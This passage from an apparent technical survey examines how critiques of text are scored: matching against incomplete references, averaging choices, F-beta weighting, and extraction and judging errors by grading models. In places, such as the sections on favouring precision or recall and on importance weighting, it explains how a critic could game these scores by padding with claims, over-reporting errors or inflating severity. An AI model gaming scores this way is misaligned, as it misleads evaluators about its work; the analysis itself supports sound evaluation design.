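Measured overlap varied by about a third depending on the grading model, but it rose at ICLR with all four models. With each model, two reviews flagged by a detector of machine-written text also overlapped more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper, by between 4.2 and 10.0 points. On a single paper, Luna's measurement differed from another model's by 5.5 points on average, half the typical level of overlap. Match-based scores are therefore safer for comparing groups of critiques graded by the same model than for judging one critique.

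#### What changed at ICLR

On the full set of papers, overlap between reviewers at ICLR rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviewers made about the same number of claims per review, 7.2 in 2026 and 7.3 in 2027, but the average number of problems that two reviewers both raised rose from 0.61 to 1.10. Similarity between whole reviews, measured by comparing numerical representations of their text, barely moved, from 0.65 to 0.66, so a general measure of textual similarity would not have detected the change.

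Reviews that the detector flagged account for 5.6 points of the 9.3-point rise in overlap. Gusev calls this split an accounting and makes no causal claim, partly because overlap also rose between unflagged reviews and the detector flags about 40% of human reviews that a model has only polished. When Luna rewrote human reviews, overlap rose by less than one point, so similar wording explains little of the rise.

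ICLR also changed its review form for 2027 to ask for "critical" strengths and weaknesses, which may have steered reviewers towards the same major problems. Forms can affect overlap, which fell by 1.1 points when Gusev deleted a field from the 2023 form that asked every reviewer about clarity and novelty. That is small compared with 9.3, but the two changes were different.

#### The effect of the matching rule

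For ICLR papers from 2022 and 2023, Liang and colleagues found that 35.25% of one reviewer's comments matched another's. Gusev reports overlap coefficients of 10.0% and 10.8% for those years, even though the overlap coefficient can never be lower than Liang and colleagues' measure if the matches are the same. The studies differ in their samples of papers and their extraction, but the matching rule probably explains most of the gap. Gusev's looser rule, which requires only that matches concern the same part of the paper, more than tripled the measured agreement between people for 2025, from 9.1% to 29.5%.

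### Incomplete reference critiques

The reference critique also lists only some of the faults, which would be a problem even with a perfect matching rule. Fiske and Fogg (1990), whom Gusev cites, found that two reviewers of the same paper usually had no critical point in common. At ICLR 2025, two reviewers each listed about 7.2 problems and shared 0.45 on average. If one reviewer's critique were the reference, the other's recall would be about 0.06.

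Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The same calculation, with two reviewers in place of the two catches, gives a rough estimate of 7.2 × 7.2 / 0.45, or about 115, problems in a paper. Some problems are easier to find than others, which makes the estimate too low, and matches that Luna missed make it too high. Many of the 115 would also be trivial. But a reference critique with seven claims is clearly a small sample of what a reviewer could reasonably say.

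Recall against one person's critique therefore has a low limit in practice, and a figure such as 0.48 is hard to interpret without knowing how a second human would score under the same rule. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 scored only 30.85%, but a human reviewer scored 28.58%. The limit also depends on the quality of the work. In their ICLR sample, pairs of human reviewers overlapped by about 24% on the top 5% of papers and by more than 40% on rejected ones, perhaps because weak papers have more obvious faults.

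Gaps in the reference also lower match-based precision, even though the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues found unmatched criticisms correct almost as often as matched ones. GPT-4's precision on the *Nature* papers was 0.31 when its comments were matched against one human reviewer, and 0.58 when the same comments were matched against all of them. A critic would score best by making only the points that most reviewers make. Model-written references, like MetaCritique's, have the same gaps.

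### Pooling several critiques

The simplest remedy is to combine several people's critiques into one reference. The evaluator has to merge duplicates, or a problem that three reviewers raised will count three times. Some evaluators may want that extra weight, as in the Pyramid method for summaries. On the *Nature* papers, GPT-4 matched 11.39% of the comments made by only one reviewer, 20.67% of those made by two and 31.67% of those made by three or more. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 finds the major issues, but it could equally mean that GPT-4 finds the obvious ones.

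Pooling reviews helps precision a great deal, but the pooled list of problems is still incomplete. In Gusev's ICLR data for 2025, a third review raised about 7.2 problems on average, of which 6.4 were not in the first two. A pool also includes every reviewer's false and trivial claims, so a critic who rightly leaves them out loses recall. To compare a model with human reviewers, an evaluator has to remove each reviewer's own critique from the pool before scoring that reviewer, and should then score the model against a pool of the same size.

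The detector flagged 62.7% of the 2027 ICLR reviews, and two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped more than two unflagged ones did. If reviewers take their points from language models, a model's critique will probably match theirs more often without being any better. Evaluators who want human references should prefer reviews written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, or reviews whose origin they can confirm.

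### Checking the unmatched claims

Another remedy is adjudication, in which someone judges whether each unmatched claim is true and worth making. In the version of the Canberra critique where H4 points out the missing Melbourne years, match-based precision is 1/4. If an adjudicator accepts H4 as a useful point, precision becomes 2/4.

The adjudicator can then add the point to the reference critique as R5. The critique's recall becomes 2/5, because it now covers R2 and R5. But the recall of a rival critique that caught only the date error falls from 1/4 to 1/5, even though that critique hasn't changed. Each addition to the reference requires rescoring all earlier critiques, and scores published before it can't be compared with those published after.

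A claim that matches the reference critique can still be false, because two critics can make the same mistake. In the study by Kim and colleagues, about 16% of the AI criticisms that a human reviewer had also made were incorrect. An evaluator who wants to know how many of a critique's claims are true should judge the matched claims as well as the unmatched ones, and use matching only for recall.

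The main obstacle is that judging criticisms of research requires experts, which is expensive. A model can replace them, but precision then depends on how well that model can tell true criticisms from false ones, and the reference critique was supposed to make that ability unnecessary.

### Limiting recall to serious, agreed faults

Recall can also be measured only on faults that any competent critic should find. In the Canberra answer, the wrong date is such a fault, but the reason for the choice of site perhaps isn't. Missing one of these faults is then a real failing, and a good critic can hope to score close to 1.

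Choosing only the faults that at least two reviewers raised would leave few. Three reviews of an ICLR paper in 2025 contained 21.6 claims on average and 20.3 distinct problems, so only about 1.3 claims repeated a problem that another reviewer had raised. Recall on one paper would usually be 0 or 1, or undefined when the reviewers shared nothing, and an evaluator would need many papers for a stable average. Requiring agreement also favours faults that are easy to see, and would discard a fatal error in a proof if only one reviewer had the background to spot it.

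When Kim and colleagues counted only the human criticisms that experts rated fully positive, the share that a single AI reviewer covered rose from 26.9% to 36.3%. Some of the criticisms that AI reviewers had seemed to miss were therefore ones that experts did not value highly. Even the expert-confirmed list is incomplete, because it contains only problems that the human reviewers raised.

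## From verdicts to a single score

Once every claim has a verdict, an evaluator can calculate the score in several ways, which can produce very different results from the same verdicts.

### Averaging critiques or pooling claims

Suppose a critic writes two critiques. The first makes one claim, which is true, and the second makes ten, of which four are true. If the evaluator averages the two critiques' precision scores, the result is (1 + 0.4)/2, or 0.70. If the evaluator pools all eleven claims, the precision is 5/11, or about 0.45. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) uses the standard names, macro averaging for the first method and micro averaging for the second.

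Averaging describes how accurate a typical critique is, which matters to an author who receives one. Pooling describes how likely a randomly chosen claim is to be true, which matters to someone who has to check them all. The two methods also give critics different reasons to write more or less:

| Change to the two critiques | Averaged precision | Pooled precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.45 |
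| Add ten true remarks to the first | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Add ten true remarks to the second | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Add one false claim to the first | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Add one false claim to the second | 0.68 | 0.42 |

Under pooling, a critic can make up for false claims in one critique by adding easy true ones to others. Averaging prevents this, but a false claim then sharply lowers the score of a short critique. A critic who is unsure about an answer therefore does best to make only one safe claim.

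### Two ways to average F1

The evaluator also has to choose whether to calculate F1 for each critique and average the results, or average precision and recall first and then take their harmonic mean. Suppose each answer in the example has a reference critique with four claims, and the short critique covers one of them while the long critique covers all four.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| F1 for each critique, then the average | 0.49 |
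| Average precision and recall, then F1 | 0.66 |
| Pool all claims, then F1 | 0.53 |

Opitz and Burst (2019) proved in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the second method never gives a lower score than the first, can give one up to 0.5 higher, and can rank systems differently. Their proof is about categories in a classification task, but the same algebra applies to critiques. The two methods give the same score only if the ratio of precision to recall is the same in every critique.

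The second method can be misleading because it combines one critique's precision with another's recall. Suppose a critic makes one safe claim per answer for half the answers and many mostly false claims per answer for the rest. Average precision and average recall could both be near 0.5, making their harmonic mean near 0.5 too, even though every critique had an F1 close to 0. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores, and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used.

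MetaCritique's leaderboard doesn't state how scores are combined across critiques, but Sun and colleagues almost certainly calculated F1 for each critique and then averaged. The leaderboard gives human critics a precision of 83.19, a recall of 60.65 and an F1 of 64.02. Pooling the claims, or averaging precision and recall before calculating F1, would have given 70.15, the harmonic mean of that precision and recall. The gold scores fit the same explanation, since the F1 that the paper labels "critique level" is also below the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside it. This is still an inference, because the software's PyPI page describes a function that takes a list of critiques and returns one precision, one recall and one F1, without explaining how it combines them.

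If precision and recall had been averaged first, the human critics would have scored 70.2 and UltraCM 70.0, putting the humans third instead of fourth. The method used lowers the human score by 6.1 points and the scores of AUTO-J, GPT-3.5 and UltraCM by between 2 and 3. Human critiques are short, which probably makes their precision and recall vary more from one critique to the next.

The near-tie between human and model critiques in the gold scores also depends on the method. Human critiques lead by 0.04 points, but pooling the claims widens the lead to 1.4 points, and averaging precision and recall first would have widened it to 2.2.

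### Empty critiques and flawless answers

A critique with no claims has a precision of 0/0, which is undefined. Opitz and Burst set such values to 0. Other researchers leave them out of the average. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which tests how well language models find faults in written requirements, does this for one category of fault. Leaving them out can reward a critic for making no claims. In the example above, the critic could raise its average precision from 0.70 to 1 by making no claims in the second critique. Its recall would fall, so a study that leaves out empty critiques should always report recall alongside precision.

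Scoring is harder when the answer has no faults. Suppose someone corrects the Canberra answer so that it gives 1927 and says the city is inland and smaller than Sydney and Melbourne. If only faults count as claims, the reference critique is empty and recall is 0/0. Any fault that a critic alleges is false, so precision is 0. If undefined values also count as 0, a critic who correctly alleges nothing gets the same score as one who invents five errors.

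Scoring programs for question answering often handle a similar case by setting F1 to 1 if both lists are empty and 0 if only one is. Applied to critiques of a flawless answer, this rule gives full marks to a critique that raises no errors, but it gives 0 to a critique with one mistaken quibble and to one with ten invented errors alike.

Pooling needs no special rule for flawless answers, because any false claims about them count against precision. But the score then depends on the mix of answers as well as on the critic. If a critic makes four true claims and one false one about each faulty answer, and one false claim about each flawless answer, pooled precision is 0.80 when every answer is faulty and 0.67 when half are flawless. It is clearer to report flawless answers separately, giving the share on which the critic alleged a fault and the average number of false claims per answer.

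MetaCritique's test set avoids the problem because every answer in it has flaws. MetaCritique's units also include praise, so a reference critique of a flawless answer would probably not be empty. Recall would then measure the share of GPT-4's praise that the critic repeated.

### How far one verdict moves the score

Human critiques in that test set average 3.31 claims, so changing one verdict moves a typical critique's precision by about 30 points. Model critiques average 8.10 claims, so the same change moves their precision by about 12 points. Recall moves by about 14 points, because the reference critiques average 7.02 claims. A critique with three claims can only have a precision of 0, 33, 67 or 100. Writing more claims therefore gives a critic a steadier score, though not necessarily a higher one.

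Recall is coarser still when the work has few known faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of automatic methods for finding faults in benchmarks, lists 24 separately fixable issues in 17 questions that experts had revised. Twelve of the questions have a single issue, so recall on each is either 0 or 1. If an evaluator averaged recall over the questions, finding one of those twelve issues would add 5.9 percentage points, while finding an issue in a question with three would add 2.0. Pooling all 24 issues would make each one worth 4.2 points.

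Averaging over many critiques smooths out these jumps. In a set of 100 critiques, changing one verdict in a three-claim critique moves average precision by a third of a percentage point. But the average is still uncertain, because a different 100 critiques would give a different result.

### Intervals from resampling whole critiques

The bootstrap is a simple way to estimate this uncertainty. From a set of 100 critiques, a program draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this several thousand times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

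The program has to draw whole critiques because the claims within a critique are not independent. A critic who misreads an answer will usually make several false claims about it. In the Kevin and Nick example, Vicuna accepted the wrong answer and then based its advice on that mistake, and GPT-4 marked both claims false. Drawing single claims would treat these two as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

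A formula from survey statistics shows by how much. If critiques have $m$ claims each and the verdicts within a critique have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of pooled precision is larger than for independent claims by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The 200 model critiques in MetaCritique's test set contain about 1,620 claims, 71.85% of them true. If the claims are independent, the 95% interval is about ±2.2 percentage points. If claims in the same critique had a correlation of 0.2, which is only a guess, the variance would be 2.4 times as large and the interval about ±3.4 points.

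Those 200 critiques also cover only 100 answers, and the two critiques of each answer share one reference critique. It would be better to draw answers and keep everything written about each one. This approach also works for comparing two critics on the same answers. The program calculates the difference between their scores in each draw, which removes the variation due to some answers being harder than others. Sun and colleagues used the bootstrap to test differences between correlations, but their leaderboard has no intervals, so it is unclear whether gaps such as the 3.8 points between UltraCM and the human critics are real.

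### Weighting claims by importance

All the scores so far count a fatal error and a quibble equally. An evaluator can instead give each claim a weight $w_i$, so that precision becomes

$$P_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if not. Weighted recall has the same form, with the reference claims and whether the critique covers them.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version for factual answers in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. A long answer to "How many planets are there?" can say nine instead of eight and still have high precision because its other claims are true. To address this, their VITAL metrics use GPT-4o to label each claim vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it is true. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that are true, and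 VITAL recall is the share of vital reference points that the answer covers. Two further measures flag the whole answer, one if any vital claim is wrong and the other if any vital point is missing.

To test the metrics, Wanner and colleagues had a model answer 6,733 questions, then made two altered copies of each answer, one without the most important fact and one with that fact falsified. The table gives percentages for questions with a single right answer. Lower is better in the last two rows.

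| Measure | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims equal | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall, all points equal | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Recall, vital points only | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers with a vital claim wrong | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Answers with a vital point missing | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

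Falsifying the key fact lowered ordinary precision by 6 points and VITAL precision by 24. Removing it hardly changed either score, since an answer that leaves out the key fact makes no false claim about it. In one example, removing it left no vital claims, which is the empty case again.

The test somewhat favoured the metrics because GPT-4o both chose which fact to alter and later decided which claims were vital. Those choices probably matched more often than they would have if a human user had decided what was vital. The metrics also flagged about half of the original answers, so they work better for comparing sets of answers than for judging a single answer.

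On open-ended requests, such as a short biography, a false key fact lowered VITAL precision by only 7 points, compared with 5 for ordinary precision. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in a typical open-ended answer vital, compared with 4 of 22 for questions with a single right answer. A review of a long paper probably resembles the open-ended case, unless the judge labels very few faults vital.

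Labelling importance without regard to truth is useful for critiques because false claims get a weight too, so an invented fatal error lowers precision more than an invented typo. In the Canberra example, suppose errors of fact have a weight of 3 and everything else has a weight of 1. The invented population error (H2) then counts 3, and truth-based precision falls from 0.75 to 5/8, or 0.63. Recall rises from 0.25 to 3/10 because the one fault the critique found was a serious one.

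Weighting claims by importance reduces what a critic gains from padding with trivial remarks, and counting only vital claims removes the gain entirely. But if the judge accepts the critic's own rating of how serious a fault is, the critic can raise its score by calling every true quibble fatal. And if a critique is flagged for any wrong vital claim, critics do better by making fewer vital claims. If each has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, a critique with four avoids the flag 81% of the time, and one with eleven only 57%.

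Nobody has settled how to choose the weights. Wanner and colleagues also tried weights that fall in equal steps down a ranked list, but left them out of the VITAL metrics because using them means assuming that every claim matters strictly more than the one below it. They note that the choice would have to reflect users' preferences and might vary with the type of question.

### Favouring precision or recall

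F1 treats precision and recall as equally important. The F-beta score lets the evaluator choose:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A $\beta$ of 1 gives F1, a larger value favours recall and a smaller one favours precision. The two usual alternatives are 2 and 0.5. Here they are for three critiques of the Canberra answer, using truth-based precision:

| Critique | Precision | Recall | $F_{0.5}$ | $F_1$ | $F_2$ |
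|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 alone | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| H1 to H4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Twenty claims, ten false, covering R1 to R4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The single claim scores higher under $F_{0.5}$, while the twenty claims score higher under the other two. Precision deserves more weight when nobody will check the critique, for example when a model revises its answer automatically. Recall deserves more weight when missing a fault does serious harm and an expert can quickly dismiss a false alarm. If readers tend to believe the critique, false alarms do more harm, and the case for a high $\beta$ is much weaker.

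With match-based precision and one-to-one matching, it is possible to work out exactly when another claim pays. If $m$ of a critique's $h$ claims match a reference critique with $r$ claims, then

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,m}{h+\beta^2 r}$$

Adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of adding a match is greater than $F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$. For a critic with a current score of 0.40, that threshold is 32% under $F_{0.5}$, 20% under $F_1$ and 8% under $F_2$. So even under $F_1$, a weak critic can raise its expected score by adding claims that will probably fail.

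Language models sometimes gain recall just by reporting more errors, and in two studies precision revealed this. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared models with human annotators at marking errors in summaries, and attributed GPT-4o's high recall to its marking too many errors. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that the prompting method with the highest recall for most types of error achieved it mainly by assigning more error labels, not by recognising the experts' errors more accurately.

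Extra guesses can never lower some scores. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, counts a model as successful if any passage it names contains the inserted error. If each guess had an independent 20% chance of being right, a model with five guesses would succeed 67% of the time, so the comparison is fair only between models that make the same number of guesses.

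## How the grading model's errors change the scores

The calculations so far assume that the list of claims and the verdicts are correct. In practice, a grading model produces both and makes mistakes in both. Some kinds of mistakes tend to raise a score and others tend to lower it, but they won't necessarily cancel out.

### Errors in splitting the critique

A grading model can go wrong in seven ways when it extracts claims:

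- Omission: it leaves out a claim that the critic made.
- Merging: it puts two claims into one.
- Over-splitting: it cuts one claim into several.
- Duplication: it lists the same claim twice.
- Invention: it adds a claim that the critic never made.
- Lost context: it writes a claim that a reader can't understand alone, such as "It is not on the coast".
- Reversed meaning: it turns a claim into its opposite.

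An error by the grading model can raise or lower precision, usually depending on whether the affected claim was true. In the Canberra critique, only H2, the invented population error, is false, so truth-based precision is 3/4. Only H1 matches a reference claim (R2), so recall is 1/4. The table shows how a single extraction error changes these scores.

| Error | Precision if it affects H1 (true) | Precision if it affects H2 (false) | Recall if it affects H1 |
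|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 2/3 | 3/3 | 0 |
| Merging with H3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Over-splitting into two | 4/5 | 3/5 | 1/4 |
| Duplication | 4/5 | 3/5 | 1/4 |
| Lost context, so that the judge rejects the claim | 2/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Reversed meaning | 2/4 | 4/4 | 0 |

If the extractor drops H2, the critic gets perfect precision despite inventing a fault. If it splits H2 into "the answer gives a population figure" and "that figure is wrong", precision falls to 3/5, although the critic still made only one mistake. If it merges H2 with a true claim and the judge overlooks the false half, precision rises to 3/3 instead of falling to 2/3.

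The table omits invention because it affects no existing claim. An extractor might use facts about Australian history to add "the date is wrong", a point missing from the critique. This would raise precision to 4/5 and recall to 2/4. An invented false claim would lower precision to 3/5.

The recall column applies to methods that match one extracted list against another, as Gusev does and as Liang and colleagues do. MetaCritique's recall step gives GPT-4 the full text of the critique under test, so mistakes in splitting that critique don't affect the recall score.

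If an extractor dropped claims at random, precision would become noisier but stay the same on average. Errors that affect true and false claims at different rates can bias it. A capable model may, for instance, correct a critic's mistake when it should only extract the claim. Under the rule by Sun and colleagues, four of the five claims made by the critic who wrote that Canberra became the capital in 1937 are true. If the extractor writes 1927 instead, all five are true. Huang (2025) warns in *DecMetrics* of the same problem in fact-checking, where a splitting step that changes a false statement into a true one makes the text look more accurate than it is.

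### Errors in splitting the reference critique

The same errors in the reference critique change the denominator of recall. For the Canberra critique, recall should be 1/4. If the extractor:

- omits R4, recall is 1/3
- omits R2, recall is 0/3
- merges R1 with R2, recall is 0/3, because the critique covers only half of the merged claim
- splits R3 into a claim about Sydney and a claim about Melbourne, recall is 1/5
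- lists R2 twice, recall is 2/5.

These errors apply to every critique of the same answer, but they affect some scores more than others. A critic who found only the wrong city sizes and one who found only the wrong location should each have a recall of 1/4. After the grading model splits R3 into two claims, the first has a recall of 2/5 and the second 1/5. Truth-based precision doesn't change, because it doesn't use the reference critique.

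### How often models split text wrongly

Sun and colleagues had people rate GPT-4's extractions as a whole, so they did not count individual errors. Better counts come from fact-checking, where a model splits a biography or an answer into claims before checking each one. These counts apply to critiques only by analogy, because a biography mostly states facts about its subject, while a critique constantly refers to another text and mixes judgment with advice. Extraction from critiques is therefore probably less reliable.

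In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), two team members checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. All but one were faithful to the answer. Another 13 were correct but made no sense without the surrounding text, which left 397 that could stand alone. The checkers also found that three claims were missing. Lost context was therefore the most common fault, and it would matter more in a critique full of phrases like "this step" and "the second comparison".

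*VetScore* (2026), a fact-checking method for long answers to veterinary questions, includes a similar check of 120 randomly chosen passages. Eleven had problems. In five the meaning had shifted slightly, in three the model had not split the passage fully, in two it had left a pronoun or similar reference unresolved, and one contained an uninformative claim. After the researchers corrected the splits by hand, the scores of those eleven passages changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. This is reassuring for an average over many texts, but much less so for the score of a single critique.

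When models and people split a sentence into different numbers of claims, the model usually produces more. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators differed on 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 of those 66. Both the model and the sample are old, though, and the instructions probably matter more than the model's default tendency.

Avoiding one kind of error can also cause another. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared three extraction prompts on about 6,000 passages of up to three sentences. A model rated the extracted claims from 1 to 5 and counted the missing ones. The prompt with the lowest quality rating (4.58) missed 0.06 claims per passage, while the prompt with the highest (4.69) missed 0.25. They chose the highest-rated prompt because their study of the variety in model outputs could tolerate missing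 claims. Missing claims are a bigger problem when scoring critiques, because a missing claim may be the one fatal error that the critic found, or the one that the critic invented.

### One set of texts, several scores

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how the method of splitting text into claims alone affects a score. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models and calculated FActScore (the share of claims that Wikipedia supports) for the same texts with several splitting methods.

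Wanner and colleagues also proposed DecompScore, which measures how well a method splits text into claims. A model checks each extracted claim against its source sentence, and the score is the average number of supported claims per biography.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | FActScore (%) | FActScore without unsupported claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with hand-written examples of very fine splits | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0 | 35.6 |
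| FActScore's own examples | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| Prompt from WiCE, a fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 37.2 |
| Grammar-based parser, tidied by a model | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 | 27.6 |

The prompts that produce the fewest and the most claims per biography, 20.2 and 43.5, give the same FActScore. Only the parser changes the average greatly, and its claims misstate the original most often. One of them was "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". In this comparison, unfaithful splitting therefore distorted the scores far more than fine splitting did.

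The parser also changed the ranking. GPT-4's biographies had the highest FActScore with every other method, but with the parser they ranked third, behind those of ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B, a much weaker model. GPT-4's biographies were long and probably had more complicated sentences, which gave the parser more opportunities to make mistakes. Critics who write elaborate sentences could likewise lose points for the extractor's errors.

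DecompScore has a loophole, which Huang points out: a splitter that keeps paraphrasing the same fact can score very highly. DecMetrics therefore uses three measures. Completeness is the probability, according to a trained checking model, that the extracted claims together cover the original text. Correctness is the share of extracted claims that the original supports. Semantic entropy measures variety. The checking model groups claims that imply one another, and if $P(C)$ is the share of claims in group $C$, then

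$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_C P(C)\log P(C)$$

A splitter that returns the text unsplit gets full marks for completeness and correctness but an entropy of 0. Entropy is worse at detecting a single repetition. Four different claims have an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms), and repeating one of them lowers it only to 1.33. Entropy also rises with the number of distinct claims, so it tends to reward finer splits whether or not they are useful.

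In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) used human judges instead. Three of the researchers judged splits of 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. They asked whether each claim was verifiable, coherent (faithful to the original) and clear by itself, and whether each set of claims was complete and free of repetition. All three agreed 74% to 93% of the time, depending on the criterion. Claims extracted with FActScore's prompt were about as complete as those from the best methods but scored close to zero on uniqueness, because the prompt produced overlapping claims and trivial ones such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". That makes its DecompScore of 31.7 less impressive. The small model the researchers had trained for the task scored well on all five criteria, but they were judging their own method and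 the sample came from only 25 answers.

### Does splitting make the judge more accurate?

Evidence from fact-checking is mixed on whether splitting text into claims helps the judge by giving it one simple thing to check at a time. In *MiniCheck* (2024), breaking claims into smaller facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and helped only some specialised checkers. Magomere and colleagues cite *Decomposition Dilemmas* by Hu, Long and Wang (2025) as finding that splitting methods behave inconsistently across datasets, and they reprint two of its results on long answers from Microsoft Copilot. FActScore's prompt cut each answer into about 73 claims, and the checker's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported answers and its accuracy on unsupported ones) was 50.2%, where guessing would get 50%. A prompt that extracted only verifiable claims produced 28 per answer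 and reached 52.2%. Both results are close to guessing, so they are weak evidence about which prompt is better.

Two other studies suggest reasons for the inconsistency. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped only when each small claim came with its own matching evidence. When the checker got the same evidence for every claim, splitting sometimes made its results worse. A judge of critiques usually gets the same question and answer for every claim. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers did not perform best on the finest claims, so changing the extraction prompt can change the judge's error rate as well as the list of claims.

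That study's own method, which decides when to split, can split too little. When Magomere and colleagues tested it on the Copilot answers, it left them nearly whole, with an average of 1.7 claims each. The checker then accepted 93.7% of the supported answers but caught only 8.0% of the unsupported ones. Most of an unsupported answer is usually true, so a checker that judges it in one piece tends to accept it. A grading model is likely to accept merged criticisms for the same reason, even when part of them is wrong.

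### How judging errors compress the scores

Suppose the claims are right and only the verdicts are unreliable. Let $p$ be the critique's true precision, $s$ the share of true claims that the judge accepts and $t$ the share of false claims that it rejects. The judge accepts two groups of claims, the true ones it recognises, $ps$, and the false ones it misses, $(1-p)(1-t)$. Measured precision is therefore

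$$q = ps + (1-p)(1-t) = (1-t) + (s+t-1)\,p$$

With $s = t = 0.88$, a critic whose true precision is 0.90 gets a measured precision of 0.792 + 0.012 = 0.804, and a critic whose true precision is 0.60 gets 0.528 + 0.048 = 0.576. The gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.228, which is $s+t-1 = 0.76$ times the true gap.

An accuracy of 0.88 is close to GPT-4's overall agreement with the annotators on model critiques in MetaCritique's test, but overall agreement doesn't show how $s$ and $t$ differ. The study by Kim and colleagues provides separate estimates. On the criticisms whose correctness both scientists agreed about, GPT-5.4 had an $s$ of 702/743, or about 0.94, and a $t$ of 23/36, or about 0.64. The last row below uses the Copilot figures, which describe verdicts on whole answers, so that row only illustrates how large the errors can be.

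| Judge | $s$ | $t$ | Measured, true precision 0.90 | Measured, true precision 0.60 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.804 | 0.576 | 0.228 |
| GPT-5.4 on peer reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.886 | 0.711 | 0.175 |
| Checker given barely split answers | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.935 | 0.930 | 0.005 |

The judge in the last row gives nearly every critic about 93%. The scores look excellent and contain almost no information.

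Judges with the same accuracy can also produce very different scores. Suppose 75% of a critic's claims are true. A judge with $s = 0.95$ and $t = 0.55$ gets 85% of the verdicts right and measures a precision of 0.825. A judge with $s = 0.80$ and $t = 1$ also gets 85% right but measures 0.60. This fits a finding in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that the type of labelling error matters more than overall accuracy.

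Recall follows the same formula, with $s$ as the share of covered reference claims that the judge recognises and $t$ as the share of uncovered ones that it rejects. MetaCritique's figures allow a rough estimate of these rates for GPT-4. Shepherd's human critiques had a recall of 60.65 on the leaderboard and 50.97 by the annotators' verdicts, and GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators on 14.5% of those verdicts. If both figures cover the same critiques, GPT-4 must have credited a point that the annotators did not in about 12% of the verdicts, and rejected one that they credited in only about 2.5%. That implies an $s$ of about 0.95 and a $t$ of about 0.75.

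If a judge compares claims pair by pair, its mistakes also favour long critiques, because each reference claim could be falsely matched to any claim in the critique. In Liang and colleagues' check, GPT-4 wrongly matched 197 of the 11,255 pairs that people considered different, or 1.75%. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a critique that covered nothing in the reference would still have an average recall of about 0.07 with four claims, 0.16 with ten and 0.30 with twenty.

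### Correcting the score

Anyone who knows $s$ and $t$ can solve the formula for the true precision:

$$p = \frac{q + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

The correction turns a measured 0.804 into (0.804 − 0.12)/0.76 = 0.90, the true value. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works less well for critiques, for several reasons.

The correction fails when $s + t = 1$, because the judge then accepts true and false claims equally often. It also multiplies any sampling error in $q$ by $1/(s+t-1)$, which becomes large as $s + t$ approaches 1. This factor is 1.3 for the first judge in the table, 1.7 for GPT-5.4 and almost 60 for the last.

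The correction can also give an impossible score for a single critique. If a judge with $s = t = 0.88$ accepts all four claims in a critique, the corrected precision is 0.88/0.76, or 1.16. Capping each critique's precision at 1 makes the average too low, so it is better to correct the average over many critiques. This doesn't work for average F1, because F1 is not linear in precision and recall, so putting the corrected averages into the formula doesn't give the average F1.

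$t$ is also hard to estimate because it depends on how the judge treats false claims, and good critics make few of them. The estimate for GPT-5.4 rests on only 36 criticisms, so the plausible range for $t$ runs from about 0.48 to 0.78. A measured precision of 0.80 could correspond to a true precision from 0.66 to 0.80. Those 36 are the clear cases, and nobody knows the right verdict for the criticisms on which the scientists disagreed.

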